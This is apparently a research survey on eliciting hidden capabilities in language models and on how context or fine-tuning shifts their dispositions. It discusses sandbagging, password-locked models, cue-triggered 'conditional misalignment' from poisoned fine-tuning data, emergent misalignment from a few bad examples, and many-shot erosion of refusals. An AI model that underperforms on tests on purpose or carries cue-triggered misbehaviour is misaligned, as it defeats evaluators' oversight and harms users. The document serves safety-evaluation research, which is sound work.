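Suppose that, before testing, there is a 30% chance that a model can do a dangerous task. If the model fails a test that would catch the ability half the time, the chance that it can do the task is still 18%. That falls to 4% for a test that would catch the ability 90% of the time, and to 0.4% for one that would catch it 99% of the time. The value of a failed test therefore depends on how good the evidence is for the test's detection rate, and few test reports give any.

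A test that allows only a few attempts can also miss a capability by chance. A model that solves a task 1% of the time has a 37% chance of failing 100 attempts in a row. Someone who makes 1,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once, although they still have to recognise the success among the failures.

To assess the risk of misuse, evaluators only need to draw out a model's capabilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it. Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving evaluators an advantage, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to fine-tune it, while the public gets only monitored access. No such comparison is available for the risk of a model acting on its own, so evaluators would have to come close to the true limit of its abilities. They would also have to rule out *sandbagging*, where a model does worse on a test than it could because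 something in its training or instructions favours a low score. Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody currently knows how to justify a claim that evaluators have drawn out a model's full abilities in this case.

They conclude that regulators should halt the development of high-risk systems if developers can't justify their assumptions. They say many of the assumptions can't be well justified at present, so this rule would stop a good deal of work immediately. Requiring developers to state their assumptions would be useful even to a regulator who rejected the rule.

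### Too little help and too much

Under-elicitation means testing a model so weakly that it appears less capable than it is. For example, in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, changing two harness settings nearly tripled the model's score on a set of games. The opposite error occurs when the evaluator's hints or examples supply the answer but the evaluator credits the model.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), best-practice guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers both errors. The Network, made up of nine countries and the European Union, warns that evaluators can miss abilities that a model doesn't display under its default settings. It also warns that elicitation can overfit, meaning that the prompts are tuned so closely to the test that the score no longer reflects a general ability. In an extreme case, an optimised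 prompt stores the answers.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as having a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out. A prompt is not reasonable if it effectively provides the capability itself. For example, if the task is to translate single words from French, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not.

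This is a sensible way to decide whether an ability came from the model or the prompt, but it suits safety tests less well. Greenblatt and colleagues say their definition captures the abilities that someone could exploit by misusing a model through an online interface. But that person could also paste a dictionary into the prompt. When the concern is harm, the source of the ability matters less than whether the people who might cause harm could have written the prompt.

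Evaluators can guard against both errors by reporting what each prompt contained and what it cost to produce. Suppose a test asks a model to find the fault in each of 50 broken programs. All the figures in this table are invented:

| What the prompt contained | Cost to produce | Programs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The task alone | A few minutes | 4 |
| The same, plus a tool for running the programs and advice on method, tuned on other programs | Two weeks of an engineer's time | 19 |
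| The same, plus the public manuals for the software | One more hour | 27 |
| The same, plus a hint about each fault from someone who knew the answer | Three more days of an expert's time | 44 |

Reporting only the 4 would understate the model's capabilities, and reporting only the 44 would credit the model with the expert's knowledge. The 27 is the best guide to what a competent attacker could do, since anyone can download the manuals, though it includes help that Greenblatt and colleagues might not count as reasonable. The 44 is also worth reporting because it shows what the model could do for an attacker who already has some expertise.

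The record of effort also helps evaluators judge how much evidence a failure provides. If the score was still rising when the two weeks ran out, another two weeks would probably have raised it further. If the last week of work changed nothing, the failures on the remaining programs are better evidence that the model can't solve them. The International Network asks evaluators who refine their prompts to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, which would provide this information. The effect of a hint is easier to judge if the evaluator also gives it to a much weaker model. If that model solves 44 programs too, the hints account for nearly all of the success.

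### Guidance from METR, the UK and the EU

The *autonomy evals guide* from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, covers tests of agents that work on their own, with tasks that take experienced people up to a week. METR's guidelines on elicitation aim to estimate what an agent could achieve after plausible further improvement, not just how it performed in the test. Evaluators therefore look at why an agent failed and correct the failures that would be easy to fix. METR estimates that a small, experienced team could do this within a month.

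It is hard to tell which failures are easy to fix. If an agent finds the right answer but saves it in the wrong file format, correcting the format seems fair, because a day's engineering would prevent the mistake. If the agent misreads an experiment and gives up, an evaluator who points out the misreading supplies some of the judgement that the task was meant to test. Suppose an agent fails 10 of 20 tasks. If the evaluators treat six of those failures as spurious and the agent succeeds once they are fixed, its score rises from 50% to 80%. METR acknowledges that misclassifying failures can make the estimate of an agent's capabilities too high or too low. The method also misses weaknesses that would be easy to fix but don't show up as a specific failure.

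METR has also tried to measure how much further work on prompts and scaffolds usually adds, so that evaluators can include a "safety margin" in their results. They need one because people keep inventing better prompts and tools for a model after it is tested, even though its weights stay the same. METR measured the effect on tasks outside its main test set, to avoid tuning the agent to the test. It calls its estimates very approximate. The tasks may have suited the best GPT-4 agents of the time too well, which would exaggerate the gains. METR thinks much larger gains are likely for people who can change the model's weights.

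*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, summarises a checklist that the institute's researchers use. They set a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study before the main experiment. To guard against overfitting, they design prompts on one set of data and score them on another. They also look for gross failures to fix and try all the prompting techniques that might help. They share negative results as well as positive ones to prevent duplicated effort, and a record of what didn't work would also help an outsider judge how thoroughly they had searched.

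The institute matches its experiments to attackers who vary in their skill with models, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. It describes elicitation as unlocking or enhancing a model's "latent" abilities, but its techniques include giving the model a Python interpreter or access to the internet. Like the calculator and the search engine, these tools can supply things the weights don't hold.

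The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, defines elicitation as work to enhance a model's capabilities in order to measure the full range "that can likely be attained". The code does not use the word "latent". Its definition covers abilities that come partly from a tool or a document, so it is better suited to judging danger than one limited to latent capabilities.

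Appendix 3.2 of that chapter requires companies that sign the code to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. Their methods must minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model during a test, for example through sandbagging. The appendix mentions adjusting the computation a model uses to answer, rate limits, scaffolds and tools, as well as fine-tuning and prompt engineering. It also sets two minimum standards:

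- The evaluators must match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario they are assessing.
- They must match the way people will use the model, including similar scaffolds and tools.

This makes it easier to check a claim that elicitation was adequate. A regulator can't tell whether evaluators have found the best possible prompt, but can ask whether a criminal group with a few good programmers would have done better. The same test helps less with a model acting on its own, for the reason Barnett and Thiergart give. The appendix mentions under-elicitation but not the opposite error, though the code's general requirement of internal validity partly covers that error, for instance by having companies keep test data out of training.

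The code is optional, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could begin enforcing the rules for these models on 2 August 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' reported practices with Appendix 3.2. For example, Anthropic reported using flexible limits on text length in its cybersecurity tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it counted a success if any of five attempts succeeded. Five attempts are better than one, but a model that would succeed 45% of the time still has a 5% chance of failing all five.

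Outside evaluators often have too little time and access to meet these standards. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safety measures. It also calls for engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that can make a model look less capable than it is. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the UK institute and Apollo, another outside evaluator, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

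Charnock and colleagues also note that the code requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. They propose three levels. At the lowest, which might suit a minor update, evaluators can only send prompts and read the outputs. The middle level adds limited access to the network's internal state and might suit a large jump in ability. The highest adds full access, including fine-tuning, and might suit cases where the decision to release depends on the test. Wider access could expose trade secrets or ways around the model's safeguards, but Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with the kinds of controls that other industries use for auditors.

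### Recovering skills that researchers had hidden

Evaluators normally can't measure d, the probability that a test would reveal an ability, because they don't know which abilities a model has. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding abilities themselves. They trained *password-locked models*, which do a task well when the prompt contains a certain password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the skill without the password and compared the result with the model's score with the password.

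The experiments used open models with 7 billion weights and four kinds of task: writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining the errors in faulty programs, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large set of exam questions. The weaker model was usually Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights. The dataset for each task contained roughly 3,700 to 15,400 problems, with 30% available for recovering the skill and 20% for the final test.

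The main method was fine-tuning on correct answers. On tasks that needed a long answer, training on a single correct answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and training on 512 was not much better than training on four. MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer gives the model much less to learn from than a whole program does. On the faulty programs, the models improved quickly but never regained the score they got with the password.

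A model can't learn to program from one solved problem, so the skill must already have been in the weights. Rivadeneira Quintero's small model, by contrast, learned only short sums from 25,600 examples. The number of examples fine-tuning needs is therefore a rough guide to whether it is recovering a skill or teaching one, just as the amount of information in a prompt is for prompting.

Fine-tuning on one area of mathematics often restored performance in the others, even when Greenblatt and colleagues had locked each area with a different password. Fine-tuning on a subject they had not locked was not very effective. Evaluators who fine-tune on a harmless subject and then test a dangerous one may therefore fail to bring out the dangerous skill.

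Two results suggest that the method works less well where safety testers need it most. When the example answers came from Llama-7B, a weaker model that made many mistakes, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but worse than they did with the password. More examples didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on answers from an earlier Claude. The problem would be worse for an ability that exceeds what any person can demonstrate.

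Evaluators who can recognise a good answer but can't write one can still recover some hidden skills through training. Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked models make attempts, graded them right or wrong, and trained the models on the best ones. One version used 32,000 attempts over 50 rounds. This recovered most of the hidden skill at writing and criticising programs. It did much worse on mathematics, because the locked models were imitating Pythia-1B, which almost never solved a problem, so there were hardly any good attempts to learn from.

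A skill hidden by a little fine-tuning might be unusually easy to recover, so Greenblatt and colleagues also trained very small models, with 18 million weights, that were locked from the beginning of training. Recovering the skill took two to four times as many examples, still a small number. They also acknowledge that an ability may be hidden in ordinary models for more complicated reasons than a missing password, and that their models are a poor test of prompting methods. The high recovery rates are good evidence about d for locked models, but only weak evidence about d for ordinary ones.

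A later study got much worse results from the same kind of fine-tuning. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) recorded attention-head activity in four models as they answered the same questions honestly and under an instruction that encouraged wrong answers. Heads that were active together in the honest condition were less so when the models underperformed. The change was small, but it appeared in every model with each of four methods of grouping the heads.

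They then switched off the heads that had changed most. This raised the underperforming models' scores by more than switching off randomly chosen heads did, and lowered their honest scores by at most 1.25 percentage points. In a stronger version, they used correct answers to train a small number of adjustable values on the chosen heads and left the rest of the model unchanged.

Niyigaba and colleagues also tested this on two versions of Mistral, a French company's open model. In one pair of tests the model was password-locked, and in the other, different training had suppressed the skill. The base version had no training in following instructions, and the instruct version did. These are the percentages of questions answered correctly:

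| Method of recovery | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Other suppression, base | Other suppression, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five correct examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Writing the opening of the model's answer for it | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
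| Training the selected heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

An evaluator who only fine-tuned the password-locked models would have seen scores of 28% and 18%, close to or below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and might have concluded that the models lacked the knowledge. Putting five examples in the prompt took little effort and showed that they had it. On the base model with the other kind of suppression, the five examples would have misled the evaluator, and fine-tuning would have corrected the mistake.

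Niyigaba and colleagues say that training the selected heads recovers most of the hidden ability in the locked models. This method is the most consistent in the table, but simple prompting did as well or better on both locked models. An evaluator would therefore do best to run several methods and report the highest score on questions that none of them had used. Scores also varied a lot between runs. Over five trials, full fine-tuning of the locked base model had a spread of 17 points around its average, so a single trial could have been misleading.

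The contrast with Greenblatt and colleagues' results is probably smaller than it looks. Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds of examples for multiple-choice tests, and Niyigaba and colleagues seem to have used far fewer on the same type of test. Their method also requires full access to the model's internals and a comparison between conditions where the model underperforms and conditions where it doesn't, but an evaluator with a new model doesn't know whether it is underperforming at all. The evaluator would also need to try the method on a model known to lack the skill, to see how many points the training alone adds.

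Underperformance is easier to spot when a model scores far below chance, because such a score is evidence that the model has the ability being tested. When its instructions encouraged wrong answers, Llama-3.3-70B got only 6.5% on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which guessing would get about 25%. Unless the scoring program couldn't read many of its answers, the model must have been able to identify the right options to avoid them so consistently.

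### Does in-context learning rule out hidden hazards?

If every impressive ability of a language model came from its prompt, testers might seem to have nothing dangerous to find. Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) made this kind of argument in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* They studied *emergent abilities*, which larger models have and smaller ones lack. These abilities had caused concern because a company might train a larger model and find that it had an unexpected dangerous skill.

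Lu and colleagues tested 18 models, with between 60 million and 175 billion weights, on 22 tasks. According to *Linkpost*, a forum post about the first version of the paper, from 2023, only two of 14 supposedly emergent tasks showed emergence once Lu and colleagues had controlled for the effects of examples and of training to follow instructions. They concluded that a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language explains the rest.

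Models trained to follow instructions are hard for this account to explain, because they can do many tasks with no examples in the prompt. Lu and colleagues propose on their project page that such a model converts an instruction into something like a set of examples and then uses the same mechanism. If asked to multiply two numbers, it would behave as though the prompt already contained several solved multiplications. In support, they found that an instruction-trained model without examples and a GPT model with examples solved many of the same tasks, which they think would be unlikely if the models were reasoning. But the overlap could also arise because some tasks are easier than others, whatever method a model uses.

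According to the forum post, the 2023 version of Lu and colleagues' paper said that its results indicate "the complete lack of latent hazardous abilities in LLMs". The abstract of the version published in August 2024 doesn't make this claim and concludes only that the models' capabilities "should not be overestimated". This isn't clearly a retraction, since the project page, which mentions that peer review is complete, still says that these models can be deployed without concern about latent hazardous abilities or a threat to humanity's existence.

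The safety conclusion doesn't follow even if Lu and colleagues are right about the mechanism. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions only when the prompt contains three examples of the kind of answer wanted. A user who supplies the examples gets the instructions and can do the same harm with them whether the model already had the skill or worked out the task from the examples. Greenblatt and colleagues' definition counts such abilities for much the same reason.

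Lu and colleagues emphasize the idea that users control these abilities. That is reassuring when the danger is a model doing something nobody asked for, but much less so when the danger is the user. Even in the first case the reassurance is limited, because much of an agent's context may come from web pages, tool results, or its own earlier attempts and their scores rather than from the user. In the checklist experiment, earlier attempts and their scores were enough to bring out false reports.

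The argument also relies on the stock reading, on which only a finished skill counts as latent. On the learner reading, if in-context learning explains more of a model's performance, a well-chosen prompt might add more. In Lu and colleagues' own results, models often failed a task without examples but did it with them, so a failure without examples is poor evidence of what a user could get the model to do.

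The results also come from older models. The largest had 175 billion weights and date from 2023 or earlier, before developers trained models to reason at length. Lu and colleagues expected their findings to hold for GPT-4 but could not test it, because OpenAI had not released the version without instruction training. Whether the explanation still fits newer models or not, a developer would need to test them with examples, documents and tools in the context before concluding that they lack a dangerous ability.

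## How far can text in the context shift a model's values and behaviour?

Tests for dangerous capabilities show what a model can do, but developers also need to know what it will tend to do. In the checklist experiment, for example, low scores in the context changed only the models' dispositions. Many people assume that prompting is limited in the same way for dispositions as for capabilities, so that a prompt can call up a character or attitude the model absorbed from its training text but can't give it a new one. If they are right, developers may be able to limit a model's dispositions by controlling what it learns from. Otherwise, a long document or conversation could give a model an attitude that no tester thought to look for.

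A change in a model's answers doesn't refute the assumption that prompting only surfaces capabilities already latent in the weights. Any model can write both "yes" and "no", so a prompt can move it from one to the other without adding anything. Better evidence against the assumption would be a model learning an attitude from its context that its training text lacks, and applying it to cases the context doesn't mention. Suppose a prompt sets out an invented code of honour, in which lying to relatives is admirable and giving presents on even-numbered days is shameful, and the model then judges new situations by that code. A defender could reply that the model already knew about lies, presents and shame, and that the prompt only combined them. But nearly every text combines familiar parts, so if the assumption allows unlimited combining, it rules out nothing, just like the fixed-function reading.

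### Characters learned from text

Developers build a chatbot in two main stages. *Pre-training* teaches a network to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which produces a *base model*. *Post-training* then fine-tunes the base model to answer like a helpful assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pre-training also teaches the network to imitate many characters, because predicting a story or a forum argument requires some model of the people in it. In their view, post-training then brings out and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. A prompt can produce part of the same effect. In 2021, researchers turned a base model into a rudimentary assistant by putting fourteen helpful conversations before the user's question.

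Researchers have found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as "evil" or "sycophancy" (flattering the user). Adding one of these directions to the activity makes the model show the trait. Fine-tuning, instructions and examples in the context can all raise or lower the activity along the same direction. Marks and colleagues see this as a sign that training and prompting both choose among traits that already exist. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that such directions were present after 0.22% of the pre-training of OLMo-3, an open model, and still largely worked after post-training.

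This is good evidence that some traits exist long before a model is trained as an assistant, but the study covered only four. Marks and colleagues also warn that current methods may be better at finding features left over from pre-training than features created by post-training, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

"Selection" also covers two different ideas. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) takes the theory to imply that a base model already carries all the "ingredients" of the later assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a view in which post-training shapes the assistant from fragments of many speakers' characters and may produce a patchwork that values things nobody intended. A model that could only pick a whole character would have about as many to choose from as its training text has speakers, while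 one that can combine fragments has far more. Thirty traits that a character either has or lacks give 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations, most of which may never have appeared in any text.

### How examples bring out a character

The Bayesian account of in-context learning treats examples as evidence about which known task the prompt sets, and it extends naturally to characters. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested this extension in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model whether it would make various statements. The context held up to 128 earlier questions of the same kind, each answered as a chosen character would, such as a psychopath, a narcissist or a moral nihilist. With few examples the model mostly kept to its usual answers, but as the number of examples grew, it switched to the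 character's answers over a fairly short range.

If p is the probability that the model gives the character's answer after N examples, their formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + γ · N^(1−α),

where b measures how likely the character was at the start, γ is the weight of the evidence, and α discounts later examples. Take b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, which are invented values. Then p is 0.25% with no examples, 5% with nine, 50% with 36 and 88% with 64. A tester who stopped at nine examples would have little warning of what happens at 64. Adding a trait direction to the model's internal activity adds a constant to the right-hand side, so the switch comes after fewer examples.

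The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour on data that Bigelow and colleagues had not used for fitting. This is less impressive than it sounds, because they fitted four numbers to averaged behaviour and tested them mostly on intervention strengths between those used for fitting. The formula also fitted a task with no character in it, in which the model labelled the sentiment of financial sentences. Bigelow and colleagues had shuffled the meanings of "positive", "neutral" and "negative", so the model had to get the new meanings from the examples. An S-shaped curve therefore can't show whether examples called up something familiar or taught something arbitrary.

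### Opinions after a debate or a long read

Many users have long conversations with a model or ask it to read a book. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how such ordinary material affects a model's beliefs. They use "belief" for what a model states or does, and make no claim about its internal state. They asked a model to choose between two opposing statements, gave it a task that filled its context, and then asked the same question again. The shift rate is the share of questions on which the model's choice changed.

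In the debates, two models from different companies took opposite sides for up to ten rounds. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas, which models wrote from principles in a book by the philosopher Michael Sandel, and 30 requests that raise safety issues. For the reading task, a model read texts of up to 80,000 words, half of them conservative and half progressive, and then answered 51 political survey questions. These are the shift rates in percent:

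| Model | Stated belief, debate | Behaviour, debate | Stated belief, reading | Behaviour, reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4 | not run | not run | 27.2 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not run | not run | 13.0 | 25.6 |

GPT-5 shifted even more, on 72.7% of questions, when the other model was told to persuade it with facts and research. Models that looked up the political material on the web, and so mostly saw short excerpts, changed their stated beliefs less than models that read it at length.

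Some of these shifts may be chance. A model that picks one statement with a probability of 70% each time will change its choice on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of questions even if nothing happens in between. Geng and colleagues also chose debate questions on which different companies' models often disagree, and a model's own answers may be unstable on those. Random variation of this kind produces a rate of at most 50% on average, so it can't fully explain GPT-5's rate under persuasion, which was well above that, but it could explain a good part of the lower rates.

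The shift rate also counts a change from slight support to slight opposition the same as a complete reversal. On a separate 0 to 100 rating of agreement, GPT-5 moved an average of 29 points away from its original side after a debate, so many of the changes must have been large. Claude Sonnet 4 moved 19 points.

It is harder to tell whether the models became worse. A model counts as having shifted whether it switched from accepting a borderline request to refusing it or the reverse. Claude Sonnet 4 often refused the safety requests, which according to Geng and colleagues made it more likely to persuade its opponent that a request was harmful. Some of the shifts in GPT-5's 54.7% may therefore be towards caution. A model that changes its answer after hearing a good argument also isn't necessarily worse.

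On the political questions, Geng and colleagues report that stated beliefs generally moved towards the politics of the text, but the net movement was smaller than the shift rates suggest. Initially, 21.6% of GPT-5's answers were conservative. Conservative texts raised that share by about 7 points and progressive texts lowered it by about 1, so many of the changes in its answers must have cancelled out. Conservative texts may have had more effect because most of the models started on the progressive side and had further to move.

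Geng and colleagues tested whether a shift in a model's stated opinions also changed its actions by giving it tasks to carry out with software tools. In one scenario, the model works at a border checkpoint and can list the applicants, inspect their papers, and approve or deny entry. It denied entry to a French business traveller who had no documents on file. GPT-5-mini, acting as judge, counted this as support for stricter immigration controls, though an official of any political view might have done the same. In the moral dilemmas, the model described in its own words what it would do, and the judge had to assign the answer to one of two sides. One answer allowed a street performance without all its permits, subject to a long list of conditions, and the judge counted it as support. Part of the measured change in behaviour may therefore be a change in how the judge classified compromises.

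Geng and colleagues also cut up to 200 sentences from the reading, choosing those most closely related to a survey question. The shift rates didn't change in any consistent direction, and they conclude that a text's general framing matters more than its specific information. That would favour the view that the texts bring out an outlook the models already have, rather than the models learning something from them, since a conservative book could bring out a conservative outlook without discussing the issue in question. But the test seems too small to support much. It covered six texts and ten questions, and with 200 sentences removed, DeepSeek-V3.1's shift rate fell from 16.7% to 6.7% for conservative texts and rose from 10.0% to 27.8% for progressive ones.

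### Bad behaviour that spreads from a few examples

When developers fine-tune a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code for users who didn't ask for it, the model may start giving harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

Afonin and colleagues reported that narrow bad examples in a prompt can have a similar effect without changing the weights. They attribute this to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that instructions to prioritise the context made the effect worse. Their explanation doesn't settle what counts as following the context, because a prompt can present the same words as examples to copy or as information to consider.

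In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (August 2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues separated the effect of harmful content from the effect of its presentation. They kept the wording of eight pieces of reckless financial advice fixed and changed how the prompt presented them. They then asked 64 questions of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, taken from a standard set for emergent misalignment. Many of the questions had nothing to do with finance. Another model scored each answer, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent and scored very low for alignment.

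| How the prompt presents the same advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| The assistant's own replies to earlier questions, with a space for the next reply | 37.5% |
| Documents to consult | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers marked as bad examples | 0.0% |
| A log of the assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue in the same manner | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same request | 68.0% |

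Gemini picked up the recklessness only when the prompt presented it as a pattern for its own replies. When Liu and colleagues replaced the bad advice with sensible advice of the same length, the request to continue produced no misaligned answers. They repeated the main comparison with ten different sets of examples and with advice on extreme sports, and the gap between examples and documents was 30 to 32 percentage points. The gap hardly shrank when they dropped every question near the subject of the examples. In one case, Gemini advised a user who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off all contact with friends and family at home when the bad advice was presented as its own replies, but to learn a few phrases and get to know people when the same advice was presented as documents.

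The effect depends heavily on the model. In this table, "false beliefs" means examples that state common misconceptions and aren't harmful in themselves:

| Model | Examples | Presented as its own replies | Presented as documents | Answers per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Finance | 40.6% | 0.0% | 32 |
| Grok 4.1 | Finance | 10.9% | 0.0% | 128 |
| Grok 4.1 | False beliefs | 12.5% | 0.0% | 128 |
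| Kimi K2.5 | Finance | 1.6% | 0.8% | 128 |
| Kimi K2.5 | False beliefs | 6.2% | 0.0% | 128 |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.5 | Both kinds | 0.0% | 0.0% | 32 |

The zeros in the last row rest on few answers. A model that misbehaved as often as Kimi did after false beliefs would still have about a one-in-eight chance of giving no misaligned answers in 32 independent tries. Claude Opus 4.8, which also scored the answers, missed some failures. A person checked 80 answers from the later experiments, chosen to include difficult cases, and agreed with all 14 that the scoring model had marked as misaligned, but found another 20 misaligned answers that it had passed.

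More examples didn't make the effect stronger. With two examples of financial advice, 40.6% of Gemini's coherent answers were misaligned. The rate was 39.7% with eight, 27.4% with 16 and 7.8% with 64, because Gemini refused more often as the context grew. This result comes from a single collection of examples, but it doesn't fit Bigelow and colleagues' formula, in which consistent examples can only make a character more likely. The formula considers only two possibilities, the character and everything else. Perhaps a long run of reckless advice also becomes evidence of something else, such as an attempt to manipulate the model. In other experiments, though, very many examples of a model complying with harmful requests have weakened the refusals it learned in training.

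Two examples of bad financial advice contain no information about how to treat a lonely person, so most of what Gemini wrote about moving abroad must have come from its weights. Liu and colleagues also tried a prompt that described a misaligned character and gave no examples. It produced misaligned answers 68.8% of the time, against 41.4% for the financial examples in the same experiment. This resembles the French translation result, where two labels did better than ten examples, and it is what the stock reading predicts. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) also notes that instructions can describe a character and ask the model to answer accordingly.

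Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction-following would produce the same pattern. A model asked to keep up a reckless attitude has to work out what that attitude implies for a new question, and it may not need a ready-made reckless character to do that. The source of the text also mattered for some models. When asked to continue in the same manner, Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time if the financial advice appeared in its own earlier replies, but only 1.0% of the time if it came from a tool. For Gemini, the rates were 52.4% and 44.8%. A model may therefore have learned rules about whose example to follow that are separate from any character. Developers can use such rules to limit the effect. In each of four tests, a system message (standing instructions from whoever runs the application) that marked the material as untrusted evidence cut misaligned answers from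 between 40% and 56% to none in 105.

### Misbehaviour that appears only with a cue

Fine-tuning can also leave a model with a latent disposition. In *Conditional misalignment* (April 2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues reported several ways of producing one. They trained GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes, a fifth of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it gave some when the same questions had a maritime theme. The rate was 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip and zero when the user was bored on a road trip.

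They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions. When a system message asked for the answer as a piece of Python text, the rate was 25.0% for GPT-4o and 43.3% for GPT-4.1. The system message acts as a cue, as the label "English:" did for GPT-3. It has no harmful content, so the misbehaviour has to come from the weights.

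Developers might try to remove the problem with further training on good examples. Dubiński and colleagues retrained a GPT-4o that had been trained only on insecure code, using 10,000 helpful conversations. With the Python cue, its rate fell to 0.41%, which is low but still about ten times the rate without the cue. This is another way a failed search can mislead testers, because their prompts have to include something that resembles the bad part of the training data, and an outside evaluator may not know what that was.

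A cue can trigger a behaviour without asking for it. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that match Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 ordinary ones. During training, a system message told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. With that message and the answer format from training, the ten trained models almost always gave their name as Hitler. Without the message, seven of them did so at most 1% of the time. Some also gave that name when a message told them never to adopt unexpected characters, presumably because it shares most of its words with the original.

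Selection explains part of this well. Hitler and people who give spiteful advice are both familiar characters from pre-training. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment on emergent misalignment in GPT-4o that supports this explanation. The internal feature that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. But it is hard to think of a character in ordinary text who gives good advice unless someone mentions the sea. Fine-tuning supplied that link between a cue and a character. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which is a fair description, but it implies that training created a new disposition.

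A prompt can create a link of the same kind. Many of CL-bench's tasks depend on arbitrary rules for the model's own conduct, and GPT-5.1 passed most of the checks on its answers. A rule to behave one way when fish come up and another way otherwise is no harder to state. So the assumption fails for narrow tendencies that a prompt can spell out, though it may still hold for broad attitudes, which spread to subjects the prompt doesn't cover. The experiments with reckless advisers, psychopaths and political texts can't settle this, because they all used attitudes that are common in human writing. The invented code of honour would be a better test, as long as the new cases went beyond what its text implies.

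### After the context is gone

Clearing the context undoes the shift, whether the text called up a character the model already knew or taught it a new tendency. The weights haven't changed, so once the debate or the examples are gone, the model gives the same probabilities for the same question as before. A disposition from fine-tuning stays in the weights after the context is cleared, and the next mention of a fishing trip can bring it back.

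The interpretations differ about what would restore the shift in a new context. Suppose a model reads a long conservative book and then changes its answers on several survey questions. If the book only called up a familiar outlook, one sentence naming that outlook should produce much the same answers in a new context. If the model learned particular arguments from the book, that sentence should restore only the answers that any conservative would give, and the others should return only when the arguments do. Liu and colleagues' description of a misaligned character was at least as effective as the examples at inducing recklessness, which fits the first interpretation. The same test would be easy to run on the moral and political shifts.

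Geng and colleagues measured the shifts immediately after each task and left open whether they would fade as a conversation moved on to other things. The Bayesian account roughly predicts that the shifts should last until contrary examples appear or the old text drops out of the model's context, because later text unrelated to the character is not evidence against it. This prediction leaves out the fact that attention spreads more thinly over a longer context, which might weaken the effect sooner.

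Clearing a context often doesn't remove everything, because many assistants now store notes from earlier conversations and put them into later ones. If a model writes in its notes on a debate that it now opposes some policy, the next conversation starts with that sentence in its context. On the selection account, a sentence like this could be enough to bring the whole attitude back, and a developer who reads the notes might see nothing in it to worry about.

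## Can short tests bound what a long-running agent will do?

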